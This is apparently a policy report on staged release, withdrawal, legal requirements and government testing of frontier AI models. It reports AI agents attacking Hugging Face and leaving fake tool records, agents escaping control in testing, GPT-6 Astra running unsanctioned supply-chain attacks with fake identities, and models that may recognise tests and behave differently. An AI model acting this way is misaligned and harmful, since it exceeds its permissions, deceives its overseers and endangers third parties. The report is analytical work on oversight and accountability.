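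It makes more sense to base the length of the stage on the rate of harmful events that would be tolerable. If the developer and reviewer will accept at most 100 events in 10 million uses, they need 300,000 uses without an event, or 600,000 if the monitors catch only half of them. 200 customers who each use the model 100 times a day would reach 600,000 uses in 30 days. If the developer and reviewer will accept at most one event in 10 million uses, the same customers would need more than eight years. Use without incident can therefore support a claim about fairly common harms, such as leaked customer data, but not about a catastrophe. For a claim about a catastrophe, the reviewer has to depend on capability tests, attacks on the safeguards, and an argument about why the event is unlikely.

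Developers could also be tempted to restart the count after each bad event until they get a clean run. If the true rate is exactly at the limit, one trial has a 5% chance of coming out clean by luck, but the chance that at least one of five trials does is 23%. Restarting is reasonable when the developer has changed the model or safeguards enough to make the old results irrelevant, but the reviewer should decide whether it has.

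### Early users are different

The rule of three assumes that each use is an independent sample from the same population. But the risk often depends on who the user is, and 10,000 uses by 200 vetted companies come from only 200 users. If none of the 200 tries to misuse the model, the rule gives an upper limit of 1.5% on the share of would-be misusers, which would be 15,000 among a million public accounts. Even that limit may be too low for the public, because the developer chose the vetted companies for being trustworthy. Project Glasswing's partners were defending software, so their experience is good evidence of how well a model finds flaws but very poor evidence of how well its filters stop criminals.

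Early customers are also likely to have capable security teams and to use the model for the purposes they described when they applied. Later customers will connect it to software nobody anticipated and use it in languages that the safeguards handle less well. The hundredfold drop OpenAI found with ChatGPT's setup may not apply to customers who build a different setup.

Attacks also spread. A way around the filters that one person finds in March may be all over the internet by April, and the rate of misuse then jumps even though the model has not changed. Agents can influence each other in a similar way. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents active on the message board as the Hugging Face attack grew, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in. Thousands of sessions with single agents would not have revealed this. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that each step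 from a model to a system to many agents adds sources of variance to the results.

A model may also recognise a trial and adapt its behaviour. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) warns that advanced systems may do this in evaluations. A trial with real customers is harder to recognise than a laboratory test, which is a reason to run one. But the model may be able to tell that it is in a trial if the developer adds special instructions or heavier monitoring.

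Developers can make a small stage more informative by inviting attackers into it. Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a site where security researchers report flaws, for people who find ways round Fable 5's cyber safeguards. A reviewer will probably learn more about public misuse from a few hundred skilled people trying to break a filter for a month than from a year of ordinary business use. The reviewer still can't use their failed attempts in the 3/*n* formula, because the attackers choose their attempts and learn from each one.

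### Widening, holding and withdrawing access

Before a stage begins, the developer and reviewer should write down what would justify the next one. To move from a limited group of customers to general access, they could require 600,000 uses without a serious event, at least 200 separate customers, no working general-purpose attack on the filters after four weeks of attempts, and a written finding from the reviewer on the version the public will get. They also need to measure the monitors' detection rate, which they can do by planting 100 harmless imitations of serious events and counting how many the monitors flag. The imitations may be easier to spot than real events, so they should treat the result as an upper estimate.

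The developer should change one thing at a time where it can. If it admits new users, connects the model to email and loosens a filter in the same week, nobody will be able to tell which change caused a rise in misuse. Making changes separately takes longer, so combining small ones may be reasonable for a model whose predecessor had a full review.

If the evidence is insufficient, access should stay at its current level until the developer meets the condition or the reviewer's power to delay expires.

 

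Holds also apply to work already under way. For the most severe alerts inside OpenAI, responders must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, which rightly makes pausing the default. Restarts need a rule too. In July, OpenAI resumed testing within days of rebuilding a server, before anyone understood what the agents had been doing on it. OpenAI says it is making clearer who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. Approval should require a written explanation of the cause, and for serious incidents an outside reviewer should read that explanation before the restart is approved.

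Withdrawal is much easier if the developer has prepared for it. Anthropic could have obeyed the June order without cutting off every American customer if it had been able to verify who its users were. A developer should be able to remove one tool, one group of users or one country without switching off the whole model, and it should practise this before launch. A withdrawal also has to cover every service that offers the model. Anthropic had to restore Fable 5 separately on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and missing one of them during a withdrawal would have left the model available there.

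Withdrawing a model suddenly disrupts the work of people who depend on it. The law firm Steptoe described the Fable 5 order as a warning to any team that had standardised on a single model, because that model could disappear without notice for an indefinite time. Customers can keep a second supplier, and developers can offer an older model as a fallback. A few days' notice would also help where the danger is not immediate, but avoiding disruption doesn't justify leaving a model available while people are using it to attack a hospital.

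Anthropic and several partners are drafting a scale that could help decide how fast to act on a new way around a model's safeguards. It scores how much ability the method adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low at least on added ability. For the most severe cases, Anthropic promises to start putting preliminary protections in place as soon as it confirms the severity, but the published outline doesn't include a score at which Anthropic would withdraw a model. The outline should include one, and someone other than the developer should check the scoring.

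### Signs that the stages have become a formality

The launch calendar is a good place to start. If a developer announces the date of general access before the limited stage begins, and keeps to it every time, evidence from the limited stage probably isn't affecting the decision. A developer that releases ten models a year and widens access to each three times makes 30 such decisions. All 30 may deserve to go ahead on the planned day, but a reviewer should ask to see the ones that came closest to failing.

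Changing a stage's entry conditions after the results arrive is a worse sign, unless the developer publishes the old conditions, the new ones and the reason for the change. So is running a limited stage too briefly to produce the number of uses the plan called for, or presenting the same evidence for a public release as for a release to fifty customers.

A sound review can also fail to cover the decision that people take it to support. METR assessed whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research, and Tom's Guide points out that METR explicitly excluded the model's alignment from its summary. A reader who sees METR listed among the model's pre-release testers could easily assume a broader endorsement than METR gave.

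Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if its findings carry little weight in decisions. Outsiders have had little chance to check how much weight they carry. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that Transluce plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses its safety test results to decide whether a model is ready for release. The study would be most useful if it included the records on GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release the tests apparently stopped, as well as those on models released on time.

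## What laws require before and after release

A law could stop developers from ignoring an outside review by making them wait for it, but few laws do this. The European Union normally expects an outside evaluation before a very capable model goes on sale, but only if the developer has signed the EU's Code of Practice. China requires companies to file with a regulator before they offer a chatbot to the public. American states mostly require developers to publish documents, and Illinois will also require a yearly audit starting in 2028. In the table, "operations" are the arithmetic steps used to train a model, a rough measure of its scale.

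| Question | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | China's generative AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁵ operations | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | AI auditors | Much the same as SB 53 | Same thresholds as SB 53 | Companies serving the public in mainland China |
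| Must an outsider review? | Normally, if the developer signed the Code | No | No | No | Yes, from 2028 | The regulator reviews a filing |
| When? | Before release | – | – | – | Once a year, whatever the release dates | Before public launch |
| Does internal use count? | Rarely | Yes, through reports to the state | – | Yes, through reports to the state | Yes, through reports and the audit | No |
| Who sees the result? | The AI Office | The public, except for reports on internal use | The audited company | The public, except for reports on internal use | The company in full; the state and the public with redactions | The regulator |
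| Can the authority stop a release? | It can restrict or withdraw a model | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Main penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | Removal from the register | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws |

### Where a regulator can stop a model

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the potential for large-scale harm across the Union. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has this risk. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by attacking it, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The article does not require testers from outside the company.

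That expectation comes from the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree that qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, will test the model. The evaluators should get appropriate access and enough time, with 20 business days as the benchmark. The company must assess the risks before placing the model on the European market and report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It doesn't need the AI Office's approval to release the model.

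A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if it judges the new model to be at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. It can also go ahead without outside evaluators if it searched early for qualified ones and found none. Because so few evaluators are available, companies could come to rely on this second exception. It would be harder to abuse if the AI Office kept a list of available evaluators.

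Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025, and Meta refused. A company that hasn't signed must satisfy Article 55 in some other way, and could argue that thorough testing by its own staff is enough.

The Commission's powers to enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the company's documents leave compliance unclear or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model and its source code. Article 93 lets it request that the company reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it. A company that refuses such a request can face the fine in the table, which could reach €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. The Commission will mostly use these powers on models that are already on sale.

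Internal use mostly falls outside the Act, which applies when a company places a model on the EU market. One of the Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, excludes models used only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product to others and do not affect people's rights. A company whose unreleased model writes most of its product code might struggle to show that this use is not essential. But OpenAI never planned to sell the main model behind the Hugging Face attack, so the Act would probably not have required a review of it.

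China has the clearest barrier to a launch. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, a condition officials interpret broadly, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, the regulator expects both before launch. The provider may do the assessment itself, so the regulator is the only outside party it has to satisfy.

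The Chinese assessment mainly tests what a model says. Under a 2024 technical standard, testers draw at least 1,000 questions at random from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The list of unacceptable content starts with incitement to overthrow the socialist system. A model could pass and still help someone break into a network. The Measures also exempt research and internal use, so a Chinese company can run a dangerous model internally without filing anything.

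### California and New York ask for documents

California's SB 53 has applied to developers since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the text. The law covers catastrophic risks, such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must also publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new frontier model, summarizing its risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A company that used no outside evaluators can still release the model as soon as it publishes a report saying so.

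Under SB 53, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party. Giving access to fifty vetted customers counts, but giving METR access to test the model does not, and neither does use by the company's own staff. The company's framework must explain how it manages the risk from internal use. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request.

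The law gives outside review some force where a company has promised it. If a company's framework commits it not to release a highly capable model until an outside reviewer has finished, and it releases the model early, the attorney general could seek up to $1 million for the breach. However, a company that changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so it could apparently drop the commitment on launch day and disclose the change a month later.

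A reviewer's findings could also matter under the law's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A company would find it much harder to rely on this exemption if it repeated a claim after a reviewer had explained in writing why the evidence did not support it.

SB 53 protects some employees who report serious dangers, but only if they report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. Outside evaluators aren't on the list, so an employee in Tomek Korbak's position, dismissed after dealing with METR, would have to look for protection elsewhere. Adding evaluators would be a small change, and would help reviewers more than many of the documents the law requires.

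New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments in 2026 removed that ban and made the law similar to California's. New York gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California.

### Rules for the reviewers

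California's two other laws regulate reviewers instead of developers. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to start selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations" by 2028, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). These are bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the scheme as voluntary.

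An early draft gave developers a reason to seek certification. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. The official summary of the enacted law doesn't mention this protection. Without it, fewer developers will volunteer, but victims won't have to rebut a presumption based on a certificate the developer paid for.

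From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone conducting a "covered AI audit" to be registered with the state. Under the law's conflict-of-interest rules, listed in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, or audit a company if a business or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's objectivity. Earlier drafts also barred auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it, but the final law does not.

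These rules could keep Accenture from auditing Anthropic, and would have excluded the METR evaluator who was discussing a job there. But they apply only to covered audits. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of an earlier version of SB 813 defined covered audits as checks on compliance with state law or assessments under an advanced safety standard. If the final definition is similar, someone who reviews a company's argument about risk, as METR does, may not have to register.

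### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315 on 7 July 2026. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) traces most of it to the California and New York laws. Its new element is independent verification. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with earlier laws' reliance on what developers write about themselves.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enrolled, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks and disclosure, and assesses its internal controls in detail. Because the rules require a company to follow its own framework, the auditor can check whether it applied its thresholds before a release, but doesn't have to judge whether those thresholds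 were adequate. The audit will therefore resemble Anthropic's yearly check on procedure more than METR's reviews of the company's risk reports.

Auditors will get better access than many invited reviewers. The company must show them everything reasonably necessary, including the unredacted versions of what it has published, but it can require them to work on its premises and can forbid notes and copies. The company can pay the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The Act does not define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether a joint sales business would count.

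The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. It also sends the state a redacted copy, and the Act allows redactions even if officials ask for access, so only the auditors and the company are certain to read the full report.

From 1 January 2027, Illinois also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state until they have filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. This is closer to registration than licensing, since the statement need only list names, addresses, owners and contacts, along with any other information the state agency requires. The main penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

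### A release in March 2027

Suppose a company had $2 billion in revenue in 2026 and trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It plans a general release on 2 March 2027. All three states' developer laws cover the company, and none requires an outside review to finish before the release.

| When | What the company has to do | Does it need an outside review? |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 January 2027 | Have disclosure statements on file in Illinois and New York | No |
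| By 2 March 2027 | Publish a transparency report | No, but it must state how far outsiders took part |
| Usually every three months | Send summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use | No |
| During 2028 | Hire its first Illinois auditor | Yes, but after the release |
| From 1 January 2029 | Use a registered auditor for covered audits in California | Only if it has such an audit |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that in Illinois, disclosure to the state starts in 2027 and the framework and audit duties start in 2028. Read literally, the Act would let the company hire its first auditor as late as December 2028, almost 22 months after the launch. That auditor might have little to say about the March release, because Illinois did not yet require a framework when the company decided to launch.

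The company would need an outside review before release if its own published framework promises one, since California can enforce that promise. If it has signed the EU Code and plans to sell the model in Europe, it would normally need an outside evaluation before the European release, but it could still launch in the United States on 2 March and in Europe a month later. American customers would then be using the model while the evaluators were still testing it.

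### Congress and the state laws

A federal law could replace much of this. The FRONTIER Act, identified as H.R. 9925 in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), would require frontier developers to plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organizations. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee after its introduction on 23 July. As of 17 September, its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December.

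The bill grew out of a 269-page draft that Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan released in June. That draft would have made large developers hire licensed auditors every six months to check compliance, and give them full access to records, staff and systems. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation per day. A violation lasting 30 days could cost $30 million, ten times the Illinois maximum for a repeat violation. The draft would not have made developers wait for an audit before a release.

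In exchange, the draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. According to Trahan's office, it would have moved the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level. States would have kept their rules on the use of AI and their general consumer protection laws. Some House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

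An audit every six months with full access would strengthen external review more than anything the states now require. But Congress could keep the freeze on state law and weaken the audits as the bill moves through committee. The draft made both expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, so that the audits could not simply lapse while the freeze continued.

Other attempts to override state law have gone less far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. In December President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered onerous, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. A March 2026 draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn would override state law only where the two conflict, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* (2026). The draft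 also calls for audits, but these would check for political bias in high-risk systems.

If a federal law leaves Illinois's law in place, Illinois will let companies comply with the state law by following federal rules, but only if those rules require outside audits roughly as strict as the state's or stricter. California's equivalent provision has no audit condition.

### What the law can do after an incident

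On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the suit alleges unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices under the state's Unfair Competition Law, and a public nuisance, which in California means harm to a community or a considerable number of people. Neither claim requires a model to have been released, so both can cover internal training and testing that SB 53's release rules do not.

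OpenAI accepts that its agents carried out the attack, and has called it a "warning shot". Bonta also alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and misled the public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

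Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents" in a statement quoted in AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). The complaint alleges that the number came from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court had ruled on the allegations at the time of these reports.

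The state wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the total depends on how violations are counted. If the court counted eighty incidents, a defendant would owe up to $200,000. If it instead counted a million customers who had each received a misleading statement, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models may matter more than either penalty, and could in principle require outside checks before the riskiest tests.

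SB 53 fits this kind of incident poorly. It defines a critical safety incident mainly by death, injury or catastrophic harm, and nobody has reported any of these from the attack. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Investigators found fake tool records in the agents' transcripts, and lawyers could argue either way about whether these meet that test.

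The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces national consumer protection law, is running its own investigation, which it opened in the summer and confirmed on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. About two weeks later, it sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* describes the subject of the investigation as potential violations, but a demand for documents is not a finding that either company broke the law.

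Investigators like these can compel a company to hand over evidence that it would not show an invited reviewer. They can also use what reviewers have published, which gives published reviews some influence even if the reviewer had no power over the company. California's complaint, for example, gives the same count of agents in the attack as METR's and Redwood's researchers did. But a company that expects its reviewers' reports to be used in a lawsuit may invite fewer reviewers or fight harder over redactions. The FTC also plans to subpoena third-party organisations, according to an Axios report cited by CBS News, and these could include evaluators. A reviewer should therefore not promise a company that its notes will stay secret whatever happens.

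### Gaps in coverage

The American thresholds depend on revenue as well as computing power. A start-up that spends $3 billion of investors' money on a frontier model but has $400 million in annual revenue is not a large developer, so it would not have to publish a safety framework or, in Illinois, have an audit. The test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that grew from $100 million in 2026 to $5 billion in 2027 would not count as large until 2028. California's Department of Technology must recommend any needed updates to the definitions every year, which may help, but only the legislature can change them.

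Anthropic releases about ten larger models a year, so one annual Illinois audit would cover all of those release decisions, and customers might have stopped using most of the models before anyone read the report. An auditor could still learn a lot by picking two of the models at random and tracing each from the first test to the launch. The company wouldn't know in advance which two, so it would have a reason to keep good records for all of them.

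Laws in California and Illinois let developers redact trade secrets and anything that could harm security, as long as they describe what they removed and why. Neither law assigns an outside body to read the original and check each redaction. The European Commission is in a better position to check because it can demand the unredacted material and keep it confidential.

States and the EU can regulate companies based elsewhere that serve customers there. The EU Act applies to any developer that places a model on the EU market, and a developer based outside the EU must first appoint a representative there. The Illinois filing rule covers companies that operate a frontier model even partly in the state. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that California, New York and Illinois have in effect set a national standard, because developers sell the same models everywhere. A foreign company can also be sued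 over local harm. AFP reports that British Columbia has sued OpenAI, alleging that the company failed to report violent activity on ChatGPT by the person who carried out a mass school shooting in the province.

This works much less well against a company that has no staff, property or paying customers in the jurisdiction. If a Chinese company published a model's weights online, Illinois might class it as a large developer, because its affiliates' revenue counts towards the $500 million threshold, but the state would struggle to collect a fine. China can tell its network operators to block a foreign service that breaks its rules, but a block doesn't stop anyone who already has the weights.

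A developer can also stay out of a market to avoid its rules, but people there may still be at risk. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026. Australia could investigate that as a computer crime, but a law requiring review before release in Australia would not have covered an American company's internal activities.

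## Government testing bodies, voluntary accords and international oversight

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test AI models with the developers' consent. They cannot require developers to take part or stop a release.

### How the two institutes get models

AISI is a research organisation within the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. No statute entitles it to access models, so it negotiates early access with each developer. CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, works similarly. It made its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) reports that CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. By then it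 had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

The two institutes first tested a model together in 2024. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, the model, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 90% of the non-expert cyber tasks and 36% of the apprentice-level ones. The testers also got it to give answers that its safeguards should have blocked. They had access before deployment, so Anthropic may have had the findings in time to use them. The model's first customers did not, because the institutes published in November, about four weeks after its release.

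AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists four subjects for testing: misuse for hacking or for chemical and biological weapons, effects on society such as manipulation, the ability to act without human oversight, and the strength of safeguards. The institute uses automated questions, long tasks for AI agents, and attacks by experts. It also runs experiments comparing what people can do with and without a model's help. These experiments are slow, so AISI uses them to work out which scores on the faster tests should cause concern.

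The same account describes three tiers of testing. Light, automated tests take up to two weeks, including checks and reporting. If they suggest a worrying increase in ability, the institute spends another week or two on manual testing. A large jump leads to several weeks of testing with outside experts. The first tier is the weak point, because the slower tests aren't triggered if a quick test misses a dangerous ability. AISI acknowledges that it doesn't yet know how often quick tests miss one.

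The developer gets the test results and can fix the problems. CAISI says its earlier work with Anthropic and OpenAI uncovered vulnerabilities that the companies then patched. Officials also learn what to prepare for, and the public gets selected reports. Government testers can use secret intelligence about who might misuse a model and how, which nonprofits usually can't.

If the developer releases the model anyway, the institutes can warn ministers and publish their findings. AISI considers the science too young for a test to certify that a system is safe, so a developer shouldn't present a completed test as government approval. Other parts of a government may have stronger powers, such as the export controls the Commerce Department used against Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

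### Three British tests and their timing

In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had finished it. The network had no active defenders, so the result was weak evidence of whether the model could breach a well-guarded one. AISI published the result about a week after Anthropic announced that it would restrict the model. Anthropic may have seen the results earlier, but it presented the restriction as its own judgement.

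The institute's next prominent test examined what a model would do without being asked. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a security exercise in which other language models simulated the whole environment, so the tested model could not reach a real system. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people will install. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3% of runs and Astra in 29.2%.

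Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports less clear-cut results than its title suggests. The 29.2% figure appears to come from runs before AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. After the change, Astra still completed attacks occasionally. It often asked for permission and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. AISI had also switched off the classifiers meant to block such attacks, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation. The test is good evidence of a tendency, but it can't show how often the released product would carry out such attacks.

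AISI tested Astra before its public release, so OpenAI could have used the findings. It is unclear whether OpenAI did, because it attributed its limits on Astra's cyber features to its own risk classification. AISI published its findings on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began the rollout.

AISI published its third test, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), on 1 December, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The test used a simulated company, Zero Energy, that was harder to attack and had no planted route for an attacker to find. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that both Astra models took control of the research systems in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A run typically took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, which was released 75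 days earlier.

Safeguards were again off, and the simulated company had no security staff to respond. A mistake in the network's router also let the models skip an intended stage of the attack. Even so, the National Cyber Security Centre, which had helped review the network's design, told British organisations to revisit their risk assessments. Giving such advice is probably the most useful thing a government can do after testing a model that is already on sale, because organisations can strengthen their defences without the developer's permission.

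### The executive order of June 2026

The newer American scheme comes from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), in which President Trump told officials to create a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". CAISI does not lead the scheme, and the order mentions CAISI's parent agency only as one to consult.

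A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. All of this is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or approval before release.

Thirty days is the maximum, so a company that offers two days also meets the terms. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14. A full 30 days would be enough to run AISI's first two tiers one after the other at their maximum length, leaving two days for the third. That would still be a clear improvement for many testers, since outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release, according to Dave Kasten of Palisade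 Research, which studies what AI systems can do, in comments to NPR.

The scheme is also narrow. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model.

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the White House would not say whether it would publish the text, and that companies left out of its briefing might have to decide whether to join without seeing the terms. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported two days after the briefing that smaller labs were unhappy about this. The government has a good reason to keep the test secret, since developers could train a model to score just below the threshold and attackers could learn from the tasks. That reason doesn't justify hiding how long a review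 lasts, who sees the results, or how a company can dispute a finding.

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the scheme voluntary in form but notes that it creates a lot of institutional machinery. Congress could later make that machinery compulsory.

### Compulsory tests, with and without a power to block

OpenAI and Anthropic both proposed compulsory government testing in June 2026, but they disagreed about what should happen when a model does badly. According to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's plan would have CAISI test frontier models before release but give it no power to block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. Anthropic wanted a system closer to aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed.

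Khan argues that OpenAI's requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the capacity to carry it out. If ten models arrived in a month and CAISI could finish only two reviews before the deadline, the other eight could be released without a completed review, and their developers would still have complied with the law. Anthropic's plan avoids this only if models cannot be released until their reviews are finished, in which case a shortage of testers would delay releases.

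She also points out that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or how much AI is speeding up its own development, and that OpenAI would have CAISI develop the methods together with the companies it measures. Another problem she raises is that OpenAI wants federal law to replace the states' frontier safety laws. If Congress passed that law first, the state rules could disappear years before the federal tests worked.

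Carvao worries that a safety review could gradually become a licensing system. He wants Congress to limit review to a narrow class of models, set firm timelines, and protect the process from political interference. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wants reviews to take "a few days or a few weeks". A few days would be enough only for AISI's automated tests, so a law with that deadline should let officials extend it when the tests find something serious.

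### The accord of 29 September 2026

The White House took a lighter approach in September, when Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's preferred term for AI). The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the text. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, assign an internal team to check these controls, work with an outside party, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

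An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". This is narrower than judging whether the company should release a model, because an auditor could find that a monitor worked as designed without considering whether the design was good enough.

The accord lets each company choose its auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single way of testing. The clause also doesn't set minimum access or require publication. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the deal's weakness a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the auditors. Her company sells AI audits, so she would gain from stricter rules, but the question is fair because, without a common standard, six auditors could check different things and all report success.

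Trump described the accord as "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. If a signatory never hired an auditor, the others could not sue it under the accord. If it falsely told the public that it had hired one, the Federal Trade Commission might be able to treat the claim as deceptive. The accord says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time, but Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) finds no support in it for doing so immediately.

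Crowell & Moring also sees an antitrust risk in the companies' promise to meet regularly and set standards. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. Agreeing on how to test a monitor seems much easier to defend than agreeing on when to release models, so the signatories would be wise to avoid discussing release dates at these meetings.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027. The group first met in late October.

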